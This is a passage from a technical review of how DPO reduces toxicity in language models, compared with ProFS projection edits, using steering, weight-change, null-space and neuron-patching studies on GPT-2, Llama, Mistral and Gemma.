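This comparison is finer than one between toxicity scores, and it rules out some differences. For example, the curves would have looked quite different if DPO had worked through a single layer while ProFS worked through ten. But parts of the similarity would appear with almost any successful detoxification. Probabilities sum to 1, so when toxic tokens lose probability, other tokens must gain it. Suppose a swear word drops from 5% to 1% and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. A word at 20% then gains 0.84 percentage points, while a word at 0.01% gains about 0.0004. A ranking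 by absolute gains therefore puts frequent tokens at the top, whatever caused the swear word's probability to fall.

Near-additivity also has a general explanation, since every layer adds its output to the residual stream and small changes to a smooth function approximately add up. It is still evidence against strong dependence between layers, such as an edit to layer 20 that works only after an edit to layer 15, but we can't tell from it whether activations or value vectors changed within a layer.

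ProFS edits only the value matrices, whereas inserting a layer from the DPO-trained model also replaces the original model's key vectors and attention weights. Inserting only the value matrices would make the comparison closer. If that reproduced most of DPO's effect, it would be good evidence for the shared mechanism, and surprising given how little DPO changes the toxic value vectors. The experiment also leaves out any changes DPO makes in layers 1 to 10.

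### Whether DPO training amounts to one shift

DPO could also resemble a projection by acting mainly along one direction. Raina and colleagues argue that a trained DPO model behaves like the original with a nearly fixed vector added to its hidden states. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two collections of assistant conversations, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, which cover helpfulness and harmlessness in general, unlike the toxicity pairs. They set β to 1, ten times the value in Uppaal's experiments.

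For each prompt, the researchers measured the shift caused by training by subtracting the original model's final-layer vector from the trained model's. The cosine between these shifts and a common steering vector v* peaked between 0.92 and 0.96. When they stacked the shifts into a matrix, its second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the second direction accounted for less than 1% as much squared length as the first. A layer-by-layer analysis found that this concentration in one direction was clearest in the upper layers, roughly 22 to 30.

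A cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 is very high in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Squaring the cosine shows that 85% to 92% of a typical shift's squared length lies along v*, with the remaining 8% to 15% orthogonal to it.

That remainder may matter, because two vectors can be almost parallel and still affect a model differently. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal states as it generates text. It identifies "sharp" directions, along which small changes cause large and erratic changes in behavior. These directions account for only 1% to 5% of a standard steering vector's squared norm. With them removed, the vector's cosine with the original stays above 0.974, but its curvature, a measure of this sensitivity, falls by a factor of up to 12 (median 4 across 36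 conditions). Steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the intended behavior in every condition, on 53% to 100% of inputs.

Raina and colleagues also describe v* in three different ways, as an empirical vector for the observed shifts, as the average of e₊ − e₋ over the dataset, and, in their conclusion, as e₊ − e₋ itself. A high cosine with the average shift would mean that training moves different prompts in a consistent direction. A high cosine with the average token difference would be a stronger finding, because it would tie that direction to the vocabulary. They do not report the number of prompts or a control, such as the shifts from ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Without a control, it is hard to tell whether the common direction comes from preference training or from fine-tuning on assistant conversations in general.

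They also tested the direction by changing the models' hidden states. Adding a multiple of e₊ − e₋ to the original model's hidden states improved its ratings from an automatic judge and lowered its toxicity up to a point, but with larger multiples the answers drifted from the reference texts. Subtracting more of v* from the DPO model's hidden states gradually undid the effects of training, and subtracting about one full copy nearly restored the original model's behavior.

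The first result was partly guaranteed, because adding λ(e₊ − e₋) to a final hidden state raises the preferred token's score relative to the rejected token's by λ‖e₊ − e₋‖², whether or not DPO has trained the model. Subtraction is the better test because it starts from the trained model. But the final state fully determines the next-token probabilities, so if v* is the average shift and most shifts are close to it, subtracting it must bring the outputs near the original ones. The experiment confirms that the shift accounts for the behavior, but it cannot identify the weights or neurons that produce the shift.

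A single direction at the output doesn't imply a single cause inside the model. According to *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, DPO shifts activations across all the feed-forward neurons of the four models studied, and many small shifts could add up to a nearly common vector.

### One pair of tokens and many

Raina and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a fixed direction. For two candidate tokens after the same prompt,

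log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) = h(x) · (e₊ − e₋)

where h(x) is the final hidden state. The gradient of this gap with respect to h(x) is e₊ − e₋ for every x. To illustrate this, they computed the gradient of the DPO loss at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the arrows all pointed the same way. For a fixed pair of tokens, the formula guarantees that result.

Jafari and colleagues caution that this identity does not imply a common direction once the token pair varies. A training pair that contrasts "short" with "dumpster" has a different e₊ − e₋ from one that contrasts "great" with a swear word. If 100 such differences had equal length and were mutually perpendicular, their average would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each. The cosines above 0.9 in Llama 2 therefore cannot follow from the identity alone. They would have to come from similarities among the training pairs or from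 how the network responds to training.

Toxicity pairs might well have such similarities, because the rejected tokens include many of the same swear words. This may depend on the behavior, though. Jafari and colleagues compared the shifts from their DPO-trained attention changes with fixed steering vectors for 150 concepts across six models. The two agreed most for broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, and less for changes that depend more on context, such as how a text frames an argument. Swearing may be closer to the first kind and veiled insults to the second, though this is a guess.

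### Adding a vector and deleting a component

Suppose DPO did act along a single direction, and that direction lay in the toxic subspace. The two methods could still do different things with it. Let d be a vector of length one along the direction. Adding a fixed vector and deleting a component change a hidden state h as follows:

addition: h′ = h + a·d

deletion: h′ = h − (d · h)d

Addition moves every state by the same amount a, while deletion moves each state by whatever amount brings its component along the toxic direction d to zero. If three inputs have components of 5, 3 and 1 along d, and a is −3, addition leaves them at 2, 0 and −2, while deletion leaves all three at 0.

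| Toxic component before | After addition | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |

The average shift is −3 in both cases, but addition preserves the differences between the inputs. After addition, a linear classifier with a different threshold could separate the most toxic input from the least toxic one as well as before. After deletion, the two inputs no longer differ along the direction d.

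In this example, the measurements from Llama 2 would be the same for both operations. All the shifts lie along d, so their matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and every shift has a cosine of 1 with the average. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO adds a multiple α(x) of v* to each state, where α(x) can vary with the prompt. Deletion also has that form, with α(x) equal to minus the state's component along the direction. Plotting α(x) against that component in the original model would distinguish a fixed addition, which gives a slope of 0, from deletion, which gives a slope of −1.

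Their subtraction experiment somewhat supports addition. In the example, adding 3 back restores 5, 3 and 1 after addition but gives 3, 3 and 3 after deletion. If the model nearly regained its original behavior on each prompt, that would therefore point to addition. Average scores are less informative because the average component returns to 3 in both cases.

A preference objective can work by addition alone. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) uses one to train a steering vector, which changes the model's behavior when added to its activations. This result shows that deletion isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that ordinary DPO works by addition, because DPO can change any weight while this method can only add a vector.

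ProFS removes toxic directions only from what the edited feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. It removes two directions in each of layers 15 to 24, for a total of up to 20 different directions, and the amount removed depends on the input. Its combined effect on the final state could therefore be less concentrated in one direction than DPO's effect in Llama 2.

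## What DPO leaves in place inside the model

The overlap measurements do not identify which weights or activations produce DPO's effect. To find them, Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO, and found that the toxic value vectors barely changed but were less active. Studies of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and a small synthetic model had similar results, though the details differ between models. If these findings are right, ProFS changes what toxic neurons write, while DPO mainly changes when they fire.

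### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium

Lee's group selected the toxic vectors by their similarity to the toxicity probe, then confirmed that these vectors affect the output. Subtracting a multiple of vector 770 in layer 19 from the last layer's residual stream lowered mean toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the first singular vector from an SVD of all 128 toxic vectors instead lowered it to 0.268. DPO lowered it to 0.208 at a similar perplexity.

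DPO reduced toxicity without shrinking or rotating the toxic vectors much. Every parameter, including the toxic neurons' key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001 (below 0.001 for the output matrix).

A cosine of 0.99 still allows an angle of 8 degrees, so a vector could gain or lose a component of about 14% of its length. The training settings also made a small change almost inevitable. Lee's group used RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of one millionth and about 1,700 steps (about 6,700 pairs in batches of 4), a weight that moved in the same direction every time would change by only about 0.002. Training on almost any objective with these settings would probably leave the cosines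 very high, so the result is not specific to DPO. It does show that DPO did not erase the toxic vectors.

DPO changed the toxic vectors' activations more than their weights. Lee and colleagues had the original and DPO models generate 20 tokens after each of the 1,199 test prompts, and the toxic vectors' mean activations were lower in the DPO model. An activation is σ(k · x), and the key k had barely moved, so they looked for the cause in the residual stream x. They subtracted the original model's residual stream from the DPO model's, just before the feed-forward block of layer 19. The shift was similar across prompts, and it moved many of the residual stream vectors out of the region where toxic vector 770 activates.

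Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model generated its own continuations, so toxic neurons may have fired less partly because the text was already less toxic. The plot of the shift uses the average shift as its horizontal axis, which guarantees that the two models separate along it. The plot does show that the shifts for different prompts are nearly parallel.

Another test avoids the first problem by using the same text for both models. Lee's group took 295 prompts that GPT-2 medium continued with a particular swear word. They applied the output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see where the word gained probability. The largest gains came from feed-forward blocks, and these gains were much smaller after DPO.

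### How inactive neurons produce the shift

To find the source of the shift, Lee and colleagues compared it with the changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, especially in the layers just below layer 19. This follows from the way GeLU treats negative inputs.

1. For any given input, most neurons are inactive, meaning that k · x is negative.
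2. GeLU turns a negative input into a small negative activation, never below about −0.17. If k · x is −0.5, for example, the activation is −0.15.
3. DPO changes a value vector from v to v + Δ, so the neuron's contribution changes from mv to mv + mΔ.
4. Since m is negative, mΔ points the opposite way from Δ. If the shift is in direction d, Δ is −0.02d and m is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.002d.

A value vector that moves against the shift adds to it whenever its neuron is inactive, because the neuron's activation is then negative. Ordinary gradient descent produces this pattern. A value vector's update is proportional to the neuron's activation times the direction in which the block's output should move. If the activation is negative, the vector moves away from that direction, but multiplying this change by the same negative activation moves the output toward it.

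The optimizer may explain why inactive neurons matter so much. Under plain gradient descent, a neuron's activation affects both the size of its update and how strongly that update reaches the output. A neuron with an activation of −0.05 would contribute 3,600 times less to the shift than one with an activation of 3. RMSprop largely removes the first effect, which reduces the ratio to about 60. At that ratio, inactive neurons are so numerous that together they could outweigh the active ones. Repeating the experiment with a different optimizer would test this.

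Small changes to value vectors can add up to a large shift if they are coordinated. Lee's group numbers the layers from zero, so 19 layers with a total of 77,824 neurons come before layer 19. If each neuron has an activation of −0.05 and each value vector changes by 0.001 in the direction opposite to the shift, the changes together move the residual stream by 3.9. A value vector of length 1 that changed by 0.001 would still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999995 with the original.

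Most neurons are inactive on most inputs, so the shift may be similar even for harmless text. If so, it would resemble a change to the bias terms, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In the first version of their paper, from January 2024, Lee and colleagues asked whether they could reproduce DPO's effect by training only those terms. The later version omits this question.

Adding a constant offset to the residual stream deletes nothing, but it works like a higher threshold for a neuron in a later layer. Suppose the offset lowers k · x by 3.5 for every input. An input that used to give 3 now gives −0.5 and no longer activates the neuron, while one that used to give 10 now gives 6.5 and still activates it strongly.

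In the patching experiments of *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of DPO's effect, so the shift would also have to work in other ways.

### Gates in Llama 2

The later version of the paper adds Llama 2 7B, whose feed-forward blocks work differently. Each neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is a product:

m = σ(g · x)(u · x)

If the first factor, called the gate, is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, however large the second factor is. Value vectors play the same role as in GPT-2, so changing one is still different from silencing it.

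DPO lowered Llama 2's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. The toxic vectors again stayed in place, since every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO. For the three toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues show, both factors of the activation became smaller on average. Because the factors are multiplied, halving both on a given input would cut the activation to a quarter. In Llama 2, however, they did not find the pattern of earlier value vectors moving against the shift.

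Llama 2's gated design probably explains the difference. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron almost always has a slightly negative activation. In Llama 2, the gate is multiplied by a second factor that can have either sign, so a neuron with a nearly closed gate can have a positive or negative activation. Training would then move some value vectors along the shift and others against it.

Saying that the gates switch toxic vectors off describes the change more than it explains it. The weight vectors g and u barely changed. The factors could have fallen because the residual stream moved, because many small changes in g and u lined up with the input, or both. Lee's group did not separate these possibilities.

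The small weight changes also affected Llama 2's other behavior. Lee and colleagues gave each model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and used an F1 score to measure how many words its continuation shared with the real one. DPO lowered Llama 2's score from 0.227 to 0.194 but hardly changed GPT-2 medium's. Subtracting a single toxic vector from Llama 2's last layer lowered toxicity to 0.171 and left the F1 score at 0.225.

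### The toxic region of Mistral 7B

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, applied a similar analysis to Mistral 7B. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about how to sell stolen art, a broader goal than avoiding abusive language. Their own method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), finds the layer where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer are furthest apart. It then trains only that layer's value matrix for ten steps on one harmful request with a safe answer, along with an ordinary question meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

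Wang's group calls this value matrix the toxic region. In Mistral 7B it was in the last layer for all 1,350 test requests. To measure its toxicity, they trained a probe on Jigsaw comments and averaged the cosine similarity between the probe and the matrix's value vectors. They also measured how much the activations entering the matrix had changed.

| Model | Toxicity of the region | Activations entering it | Safe answers (%) | Trivia accuracy (%) |
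|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 47.96 | 51.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Almost unchanged | Shifted | 87.53 | 10.25 |
| DPO | Almost unchanged | Shifted | 93.70 | 6.12 |
| DINM | 2.72% lower | No shift | 97.12 | 42.88 |

Wang and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning and DPO bypass the toxic region, while DINM partly erases it. They call this a "hypothetical mechanism" and warn that their data and their method, which they took from Lee's group, may not cover every case.

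The caution is warranted, especially for DINM. The zero shift follows from DINM's design, because it changes only the last value matrix and so leaves that matrix's inputs the same for a given text. A 2.72% drop in average similarity also seems too small to explain a rise from 48% to 97% in safe answers. The edit may instead have trained the matrix to produce refusals, since the edited model also refused some harmless questions, including one about which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

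Each layer of Mistral 7B has 14,336 value vectors, so DPO could substantially change a few dozen toxic ones without much effect on the average similarity. The comparison of individual vectors in GPT-2 medium is therefore better evidence that DPO leaves toxic vectors in place.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also left the toxic region almost unchanged, even though it has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Lee and colleagues suggested that this penalty, which is part of DPO's objective, is why DPO's changes are small and spread out. The penalty may therefore be unnecessary for keeping the toxic region almost unchanged, although the models and tasks differ.

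The trivia scores are another reason not to assume that a stable measurement means a small change to the model. DPO cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 51% to 6%, even though the measured toxicity of this matrix stayed about the same.

### Weight changes that respond to unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the things it applies to. The combination determines whether the input is unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They trained transformers with about 3 million parameters to carry out the tasks, then compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method for teaching them to answer unsafe inputs with a single null token.

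For a feed-forward matrix W, let ΔW be the change made by fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used SVD to identify which inputs ΔW responds to and which output directions it writes in. ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and this contrast was sharper for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. ΔW wrote mostly into the left null space of W, which consists of the output directions that W cannot produce. They also counted directions in which W writes very little as part of this null space.

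The abstract describes this as aligning unsafe inputs "into its weights' null space", which could suggest that the model now maps those inputs to zero. That would be close to a projection. But the measurement concerns the left null space, so it describes something that fine-tuning adds. If ΔW writes only in directions perpendicular to everything W writes, then for any input a

‖(W + ΔW)a‖² = ‖Wa‖² + ‖ΔWa‖²

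The old output is still there in full, with a new component alongside it. ProFS does the reverse:

‖(I − P)Wa‖² = ‖Wa‖² − ‖PWa‖²

Projection on the output side, (I − P)W, changes W by −PW. This change lies in directions where W does write, because its purpose is to remove that output. Projection on the input side, W(I − P), changes W by −WP, which also writes only where W already could. Neither projection can therefore account for a change in directions where W doesn't write.

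Adding a component to the weights can switch neurons off. Suppose the old matrix gives two neurons the inputs (2, 2), and fine-tuning adds (−3, 3), which is perpendicular to (2, 2). The inputs become (−1, 5), so the first neuron switches off and the second fires more strongly. The null-space result is therefore compatible with the drop in toxic activations in GPT-2 medium, even though nothing in W has been deleted.

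ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs, but a projection may do the same. ProFS changes a layer's output by −PWa, which is large only when the layer would otherwise write along the deleted directions, so the change may also be small on harmless text. The two methods differ more clearly in where they write.

Chance accounts for some of the reported alignment. The first feed-forward matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so it cannot reach at least 576 output dimensions, which make up its left null space. A random direction would have 75% of its squared length there. The comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is more informative, since those changes lay much less in the left null space. Jain and colleagues also report the same pattern for the second matrix, which has only 192 outputs and whose shape therefore doesn't force it to have a large left null space.

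They also replaced W with W + αΔW and varied α. As α rose, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart, while behavior on safe inputs stayed nearly the same. Increasing α beyond 1 strengthened the effect. This is causal evidence that ΔW produces the safety behavior. By contrast, scaling the ProFS change beyond α = 1 would bring back the deleted component with its sign reversed.

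The DPO results come only from the small synthetic models, trained with a modified loss that gave the rejected answer a tenth or a fiftieth of the preferred answer's weight. Jain's group found similar patterns in Llama 2 by comparing the base model with the chat model. Meta had not released a version between the two, so the comparison combines the effects of instruction tuning and safety training. Meta trained the chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, not DPO.

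### The same value vectors after ProFS

After ProFS, a toxic neuron can keep firing without writing along the deleted directions. The table uses a GPT-2 neuron with the earlier example's value vector, (3, 4), where the first axis is toxic. It compares the neuron's contribution to the residual stream after an offset that lowers k · x by 3.5 with its contribution after ProFS, leaving out any effect of edits in earlier layers.

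| k · x before | Original contribution | With the offset | With ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (9.0, 12.0) | (−0.5, −0.6) | (0, 12.0) |
| 10 | (30.0, 40.0) | (19.5, 26.0) | (0, 40.0) |

For the weaker input, the offset reduces the neuron's activation to almost zero, which removes almost all of its harmless component along with the toxic one. For the stronger input, it leaves about two-thirds of both. ProFS removes the toxic component and keeps the harmless one for both inputs.

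Cosine similarity, the measure Lee's group used, would miss much of what ProFS does. Deleting 2 of 1,024 dimensions from a randomly oriented value vector typically removes 0.2% of its squared length and leaves a cosine of 0.999. Most value vectors might therefore stay above the 0.99 threshold even after a projection. The toxic vectors are more likely to fall below it, as in the example, where changing (3, 4) to (0, 4) gives a cosine of 0.8.

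The reported cosines still limit how much DPO can have deleted. If the toxic component makes up more than about 14% of a value vector's length, removing it entirely would bring the cosine below 0.99. DPO cannot have done that to any vector in GPT-2 medium. For vectors with a smaller toxic component, the cosine alone doesn't show whether DPO removed it. A direct test would be to measure the length of each value vector's component in the ProFS subspace before and after DPO. If DPO approximates the edit, these lengths should fall toward zero.

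Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge the finding about DPO in their survey of earlier work, where they cite Lee's paper for the view that some aligned models redirect activations away from toxic regions. That view is compatible with their claim about DPO's first gradient step, but it makes the claim harder to extend to a fully trained model.

### Stable weights and changing features

Later work commonly says that DPO leaves toxic ability in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) repeats the account of distributed offsets, citing Lee's group. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes current alignment techniques as largely "output suppressors" and proposes erasing toxic representations instead. These descriptions do not independently confirm the measurements in GPT-2 medium.

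DPO leaves the weights largely in place, but it can change what the model computes from its input. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference-training methods on three model architectures, using linear probes and methods that split internal states into features. DPO often rotated or weakened features and made preferences harder to read with a linear probe, although the effects depended partly on the architecture. Such changes can occur even when each weight has barely moved. For instance, a feature weakens if the neurons that produce it fire less.

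Lee's group selected the toxic neurons using a toxicity probe, a single direction taken from the original model. The finding that DPO barely changes the weights covers every parameter, so it doesn't depend on the probe. But the measured drop in activations depends on which neurons the probe selects, and veiled insults or threats may involve neurons that it ranks low. If DPO also rotates features, a probe trained on the original model may misjudge how much toxic information remains after DPO. Retraining the probe on the DPO model would show whether that information has disappeared or only moved to another direction.

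## Patching and ablation experiments on toxic neurons

According to the bypass account, DPO reduces toxicity by keeping toxic neurons from firing. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a team led by Yushi Yang at Oxford tested this account by copying activations from DPO-trained models into the original ones. The toxic neurons accounted for less than half of DPO's effect, and for almost none of it in two of the four models. Andrew Lee, who led the study that proposed the bypass account, is a co-author.

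### Copying activations between models

Yang's group kept every weight of the original model and changed only the activations of chosen neurons. For each one, they took the DPO model's average activation over the 1,199 test prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They then held the neuron at that average while the original model generated text, and compared the drop in toxicity with DPO's:

share = (toxicity before − toxicity after patching) / (toxicity before − toxicity after DPO)

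One experiment patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to each model's toxicity probe. Another patched a smaller set of neurons, each with a value vector whose ten most promoted tokens included at least one that GPT-4o judged toxic.

| Model | Share from 256 neurons | Size of smaller set | Share from smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 7 | 2.0% |
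| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 3 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 14 | 0.6% |

On GPT-2 medium, patching the 256 neurons lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. On Llama and Gemma, patching changed the score by less than 0.01. The scores have no error bars, so the true effect on those two models could be zero.

Some of the difference between models may come from patching 256 neurons in each, which is one in 384 neurons in GPT-2 medium but one in 1,792 in Llama and Mistral. Patching the same fraction of neurons in each model would be a fairer comparison.

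Holding a neuron at its average activation after DPO also changes the neuron's activation more than DPO does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on one toxic prompt in ten and 0 on the others, and DPO halves the 6. Its average after DPO is 0.3, so the patch lowers the activation on the toxic prompt from 6 to 0.3, while DPO lowers it only to 3. The patch should therefore exaggerate the effect of dampening toxic neurons that fire rarely but strongly, which makes the low shares more convincing.

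In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, an earlier version of the paper, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied only GPT-2 medium and scored the model's output with Perspective. They patched 128 toxic neurons, then tried the more drastic intervention of setting the activations to zero, which gave similar results.

| Intervention on GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | – |
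| Patch 128 toxic neurons | 0.404 | 20% |
| Patch the 36 with positive activations | 0.409 | 18% |
| Set all 128 to zero | 0.409 | 18% |
| Set the 36 to zero | 0.398 | 22% |
| DPO | 0.208 | 100% |

Silencing 36 neurons worked better than silencing all 128 because the other 92 had slightly negative activations on average. For example, a neuron with a toxic component of 1 and an activation of −0.1 writes −0.1 along the toxic direction, so setting its activation to zero removes a small contribution against toxicity.

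### Why the estimate kept changing

Yang, Sondej and colleagues have published three different estimates of how much toxic neurons contribute: 31.8% in *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), 4.9% in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, and 2.5% to 24%, depending on the model, in the 2025 conference paper.

Part of the reason is that they changed what they were measuring. The range from 2025 is a share of the toxicity score. The two figures from 2024 are shares of a projection, which for each neuron is

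(m_before v_before − m_after v_after) · w

where w is the toxicity probe scaled to length one. This measures how much less the neuron writes along the probe after DPO. It does not count the neuron's indirect effects through later layers.

The choice of measure makes a large difference even within one paper. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, the toxic neurons with positive activations account for 4.9% of the reduction when measured by projection but 18% when measured by patching. Different denominators may explain much of this gap. Many neurons write more along the probe after DPO, and the projection figure seems to include only those that write less. If some neurons reduce the projection by 10 in total and others increase it by 7, the net reduction is 3. A group that contributes 0.5 accounts for 5% of the gross reduction but 17% of the net reduction.

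The most likely explanation for the fall from 31.8% to 4.9% is a narrower definition of a toxic neuron. A difference in measure can't explain it, since both figures are projections on GPT-2 medium. An early draft's appendix calls neurons ranked 3,000 to 3,200 by their contribution "toxic neurons", while the later version uses the term only for the 128 most similar to the probe. The 31.8% therefore probably covers every neuron that points even slightly toward toxicity and whose positive activation fell.

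### Four groups of neurons

The most toxic neurons explain little of the effect, so the rest must come from elsewhere. Yang's group looked at all feed-forward neurons and found that 52% to 58% contributed less in the probe's direction after DPO, while the others contributed more. They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points toward the probe (T, toxic) or away from it (A, anti-toxic) and whether the activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N).

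| Group | Effect before DPO | Change in activation after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| TP | Adds toxicity | Falls |
| TN | Opposes toxicity | Becomes more negative |
| AP | Opposes toxicity | Rises |
| AN | Adds toxicity | Becomes less negative |

The AN group is the least intuitive. One neuron in GPT-2 medium has an anti-toxic value vector, but a negative activation reverses the vector's sign, so the neuron promotes "darn", "kidding" and "freaking" when it is nominally inactive. DPO can reduce this effect by bringing the activation closer to zero. In GPT-2 medium, where 87% of neurons have negative average activations, TN and AN make up 90% of the neurons that write less along the probe. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size.

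Yang's group then patched the groups one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place. The table gives Detoxify scores.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
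| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO model, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did on GPT-2 medium and Mistral. It achieved 85% of DPO's reduction on Llama and 94% on Gemma. Patching can lower toxicity more than DPO because it copies only the changes that reduce the projection and leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. When Yang's group patched only those neurons, toxicity rose on every model, to 0.853 on GPT-2 medium.

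Unlike ProFS, patching leaves the model's original value vectors unchanged, so a large drop in toxicity is possible without deleting anything from them.

The groups in the table interact, though, so none has a fixed share of the effect. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-2 medium, patching TP alone lowered toxicity by 0.118 and patching AN alone lowered it by 0.043. Patching both lowered it by 0.214, a third more than the two separate reductions combined. On Mistral, patching the whole TP group, about 70,000 neurons, lowered toxicity less than patching the 256 most toxic neurons.

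### Selecting the neurons that helped

The four groups are weaker evidence about DPO than the scores suggest, because Yang et al. chose neurons whose contribution along the probe fell after DPO. If each neuron's activation were equally likely to rise or fall at random, about half the neurons would still contribute less along the probe. Those neurons would fall into the same four groups, and patching only them would probably still lower toxicity. The direction of activation change in each group isn't a separate finding either, because if a neuron's value vector points toward the probe and stays fixed, its contribution along the probe can fall only if the neuron's activation falls.

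Several of the numbers look close to random. In Llama, each group contains 24.4% to 25.5% of the selected neurons. Across the four models, the correlation between a neuron's similarity to the probe and its change in activation is at most 0.004. The appendix calls the shifts "largely random", although the main text says that DPO "delicately redistributes" toxic signals.

The changes are probably not entirely random. Gemma has about 240,000 neurons, and that many fair coin flips would rarely split as unevenly as 51.75% to 48.25%, although neurons are not independent in the way coin flips are. The net change also reduces toxicity in most of the later layers. There seems to be a small, consistent push against toxicity among many changes that mostly cancel out. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same model on neutral text, then patch the neurons that happened to write less along the probe.

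The text used to compute the averages is another confound. Each model apparently generated its own continuations, as in Lee's measurements, so putting the DPO averages into the original model could make its output less toxic regardless of what DPO had changed. Running both models on the same text and copying activations token by token would avoid both this confound and the distortion caused by averaging.

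Patching all four groups holds 58% of GPT-2 medium's feed-forward neurons at constant values, yet the model's log perplexity stays at 3.08. It would be very surprising if the model predicted Wikipedia text equally well with that many neurons fixed. In the 2024 version, the patch acted only at the last token position, so it may not have affected most of the predictions in the perplexity test. The F1 score, which depends on generated text, fell from 0.193 to 0.170.

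### Imitating DPO without training

As a further test of their explanation, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce DPO's effect without using a DPO model. They sorted neurons by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation, then changed the activations of a chosen fraction by 1% while the model generated text. Neurons that added toxicity were scaled down, and neurons that opposed it were scaled up. If tᵢ is the component of value vector i along the probe, the immediate change in the layer's toxic output is

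−0.01 Σ |mᵢtᵢ|

where the sum runs over the edited neurons. Every term has the same sign, so nothing cancels. This may be why such small changes are enough, when DPO changes activations by an average of 0.7% in Llama and 17% in Mistral.

With 55% of the neurons edited, the results were:

| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | F1, original | F1, DPO | F1, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
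| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit matched or beat DPO on toxicity and hardly changed perplexity. But it lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, while DPO left F1 almost unchanged. Editing 80% of the neurons lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.045 and its F1 to 0.186.

The method does not need a trained probe. Yang's group replaced the probe with the difference between the average output vector of five swear words and that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". When they edited 60% of neurons, this version beat DPO on Gemma and Mistral and came close on the other two models.

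A similar toxicity score doesn't show that the edit works the way DPO does. The edit moves every chosen neuron in the direction that lowers toxicity, whereas DPO moves nearly half of all neurons in the direction that raises it. The edit is in effect a form of steering spread over many layers.

One result also conflicts with the explanation that small shifts simply add up. If they did, changing half the neurons by 5% should reduce toxicity much more than changing 55% of them by 1%. It reduced toxicity less on all four models. On Mistral, the toxicity score was 0.264 with the 5% change and 0.125 with the 1% change. The paper does not explain this.

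### One toxic direction or several

All of these experiments treat toxicity as a single direction, while ProFS deletes two or more. Yang's group tried to extend the analysis to a subspace in GPT-2 medium. They applied SVD to 128 toxic value vectors and kept three directions, which promote swear words, mild insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed toward toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons wrote less along one direction and more along another. The group could not sort such neurons into groups, so they returned to the single probe.

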